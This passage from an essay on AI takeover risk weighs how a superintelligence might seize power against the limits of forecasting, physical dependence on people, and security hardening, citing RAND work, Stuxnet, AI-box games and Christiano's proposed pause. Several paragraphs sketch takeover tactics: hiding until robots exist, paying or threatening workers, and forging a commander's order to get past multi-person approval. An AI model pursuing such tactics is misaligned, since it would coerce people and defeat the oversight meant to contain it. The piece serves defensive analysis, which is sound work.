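Some things are hard to predict no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. An AI that starts with measurements 1,000 times as precise gains only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly 1,000. A further 1,000-fold improvement gains another 20 days. If politics and war work in a similar way, a superintelligence can't expect a takeover to go exactly as it planned years in advance.

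The AI may not need to predict far ahead. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast because it reacts to the temperature as it changes. Similarly, an AI that notices changes and adjusts its plans within minutes could beat opponents who need days to meet, even if they can't see far ahead either. It could also prepare for several possible outcomes. Unpredictability helps people most if the AI needs a single plan to work the first time, for example because a failed attempt would expose it.

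Physical limits are probably a greater obstacle for the AI. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still supply most of these. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose power, so doing so is a poor strategy until robots can replace human workers. Vermeer had to assume that the AI could survive without human maintainers, and the AI in *AI 2027* builds its factories before it attacks.

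However, an AI could take power while it still depended on people. It would need workers to keep power stations running, but it could pay or threaten them, as human rulers do. It could also stay hidden while companies build the robots it needs. Its dependence on people therefore gives them some time, but less as they automate more of the economy.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly had tactical uses and rarely the strategic effects that many strategists expected. Sulmeyer attributes this to three characteristics and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. The record is mildly reassuring about an AI whose only weapon is hacking. It is weaker evidence about one that can run thousands of operations at once and combine them with bribery, propaganda and drones.

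### Making the world harder to attack

People could use the time before a crisis to protect the systems an AI would most likely try to control. Researchers at RAND have argued that familiar security measures might hold up even against a superintelligence. These include keeping critical computers off the internet, limiting how much data can leave a building, and using encryption. The researchers also suggest requiring several people to approve any dangerous action.

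Requiring several people to agree relies on the same arithmetic as the search for copies, but here it favours the defenders. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one guard to open a door. If it must persuade each of five guards separately, its chance is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. The independence assumption is just as fragile as before, because a forged order from their commander could convince all five at once. The AI can also try elsewhere, and with 1,000 such doors, the chance that at least one opens rises to about 1%.

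Critics reply that human attackers have already beaten many of these measures. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, apparently on USB drives. In the 2000s Yudkowsky played several games in which he pretended to be an AI locked in a computer, and in some of them he talked the other player into letting him out. A superintelligence might also invent a weapon that nobody has prepared for.

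These objections show that hardening can't guarantee safety, but it could still force an AI to take longer, use more resources or reveal itself earlier. Early detection allows the local measures that Vermeer left out. Hand-operated valves at a waterworks, for example, would let a town keep its water even if it had to disconnect every computer. They would also make a shutdown less disruptive, so officials would be quicker to order one.

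The players in RAND's exercise asked for much the same things. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and shutdown switches built into machines, as well as secure communications and a direct line to China for discussing a rogue AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends greater resilience, as part of a strategy that doesn't depend on winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down. Such measures also help against hackers, hostile states and storms, so they are worth having even if Pinker is right. The main difficulty is that replacing equipment in thousands of waterworks and power stations could take years.

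Christiano therefore proposes that developers stop improving their training algorithms now, until they can protect them from theft. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a developer later paused because its AI looked dangerous, whoever had stolen the methods could carry on. The AI would then exist on computers that the developer couldn't turn off, even if it had never escaped.

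He admits that few people share his view. Competition also makes a pause difficult because each company expects the others to continue. He thinks fixing the security problems would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within that year if nobody slows down.
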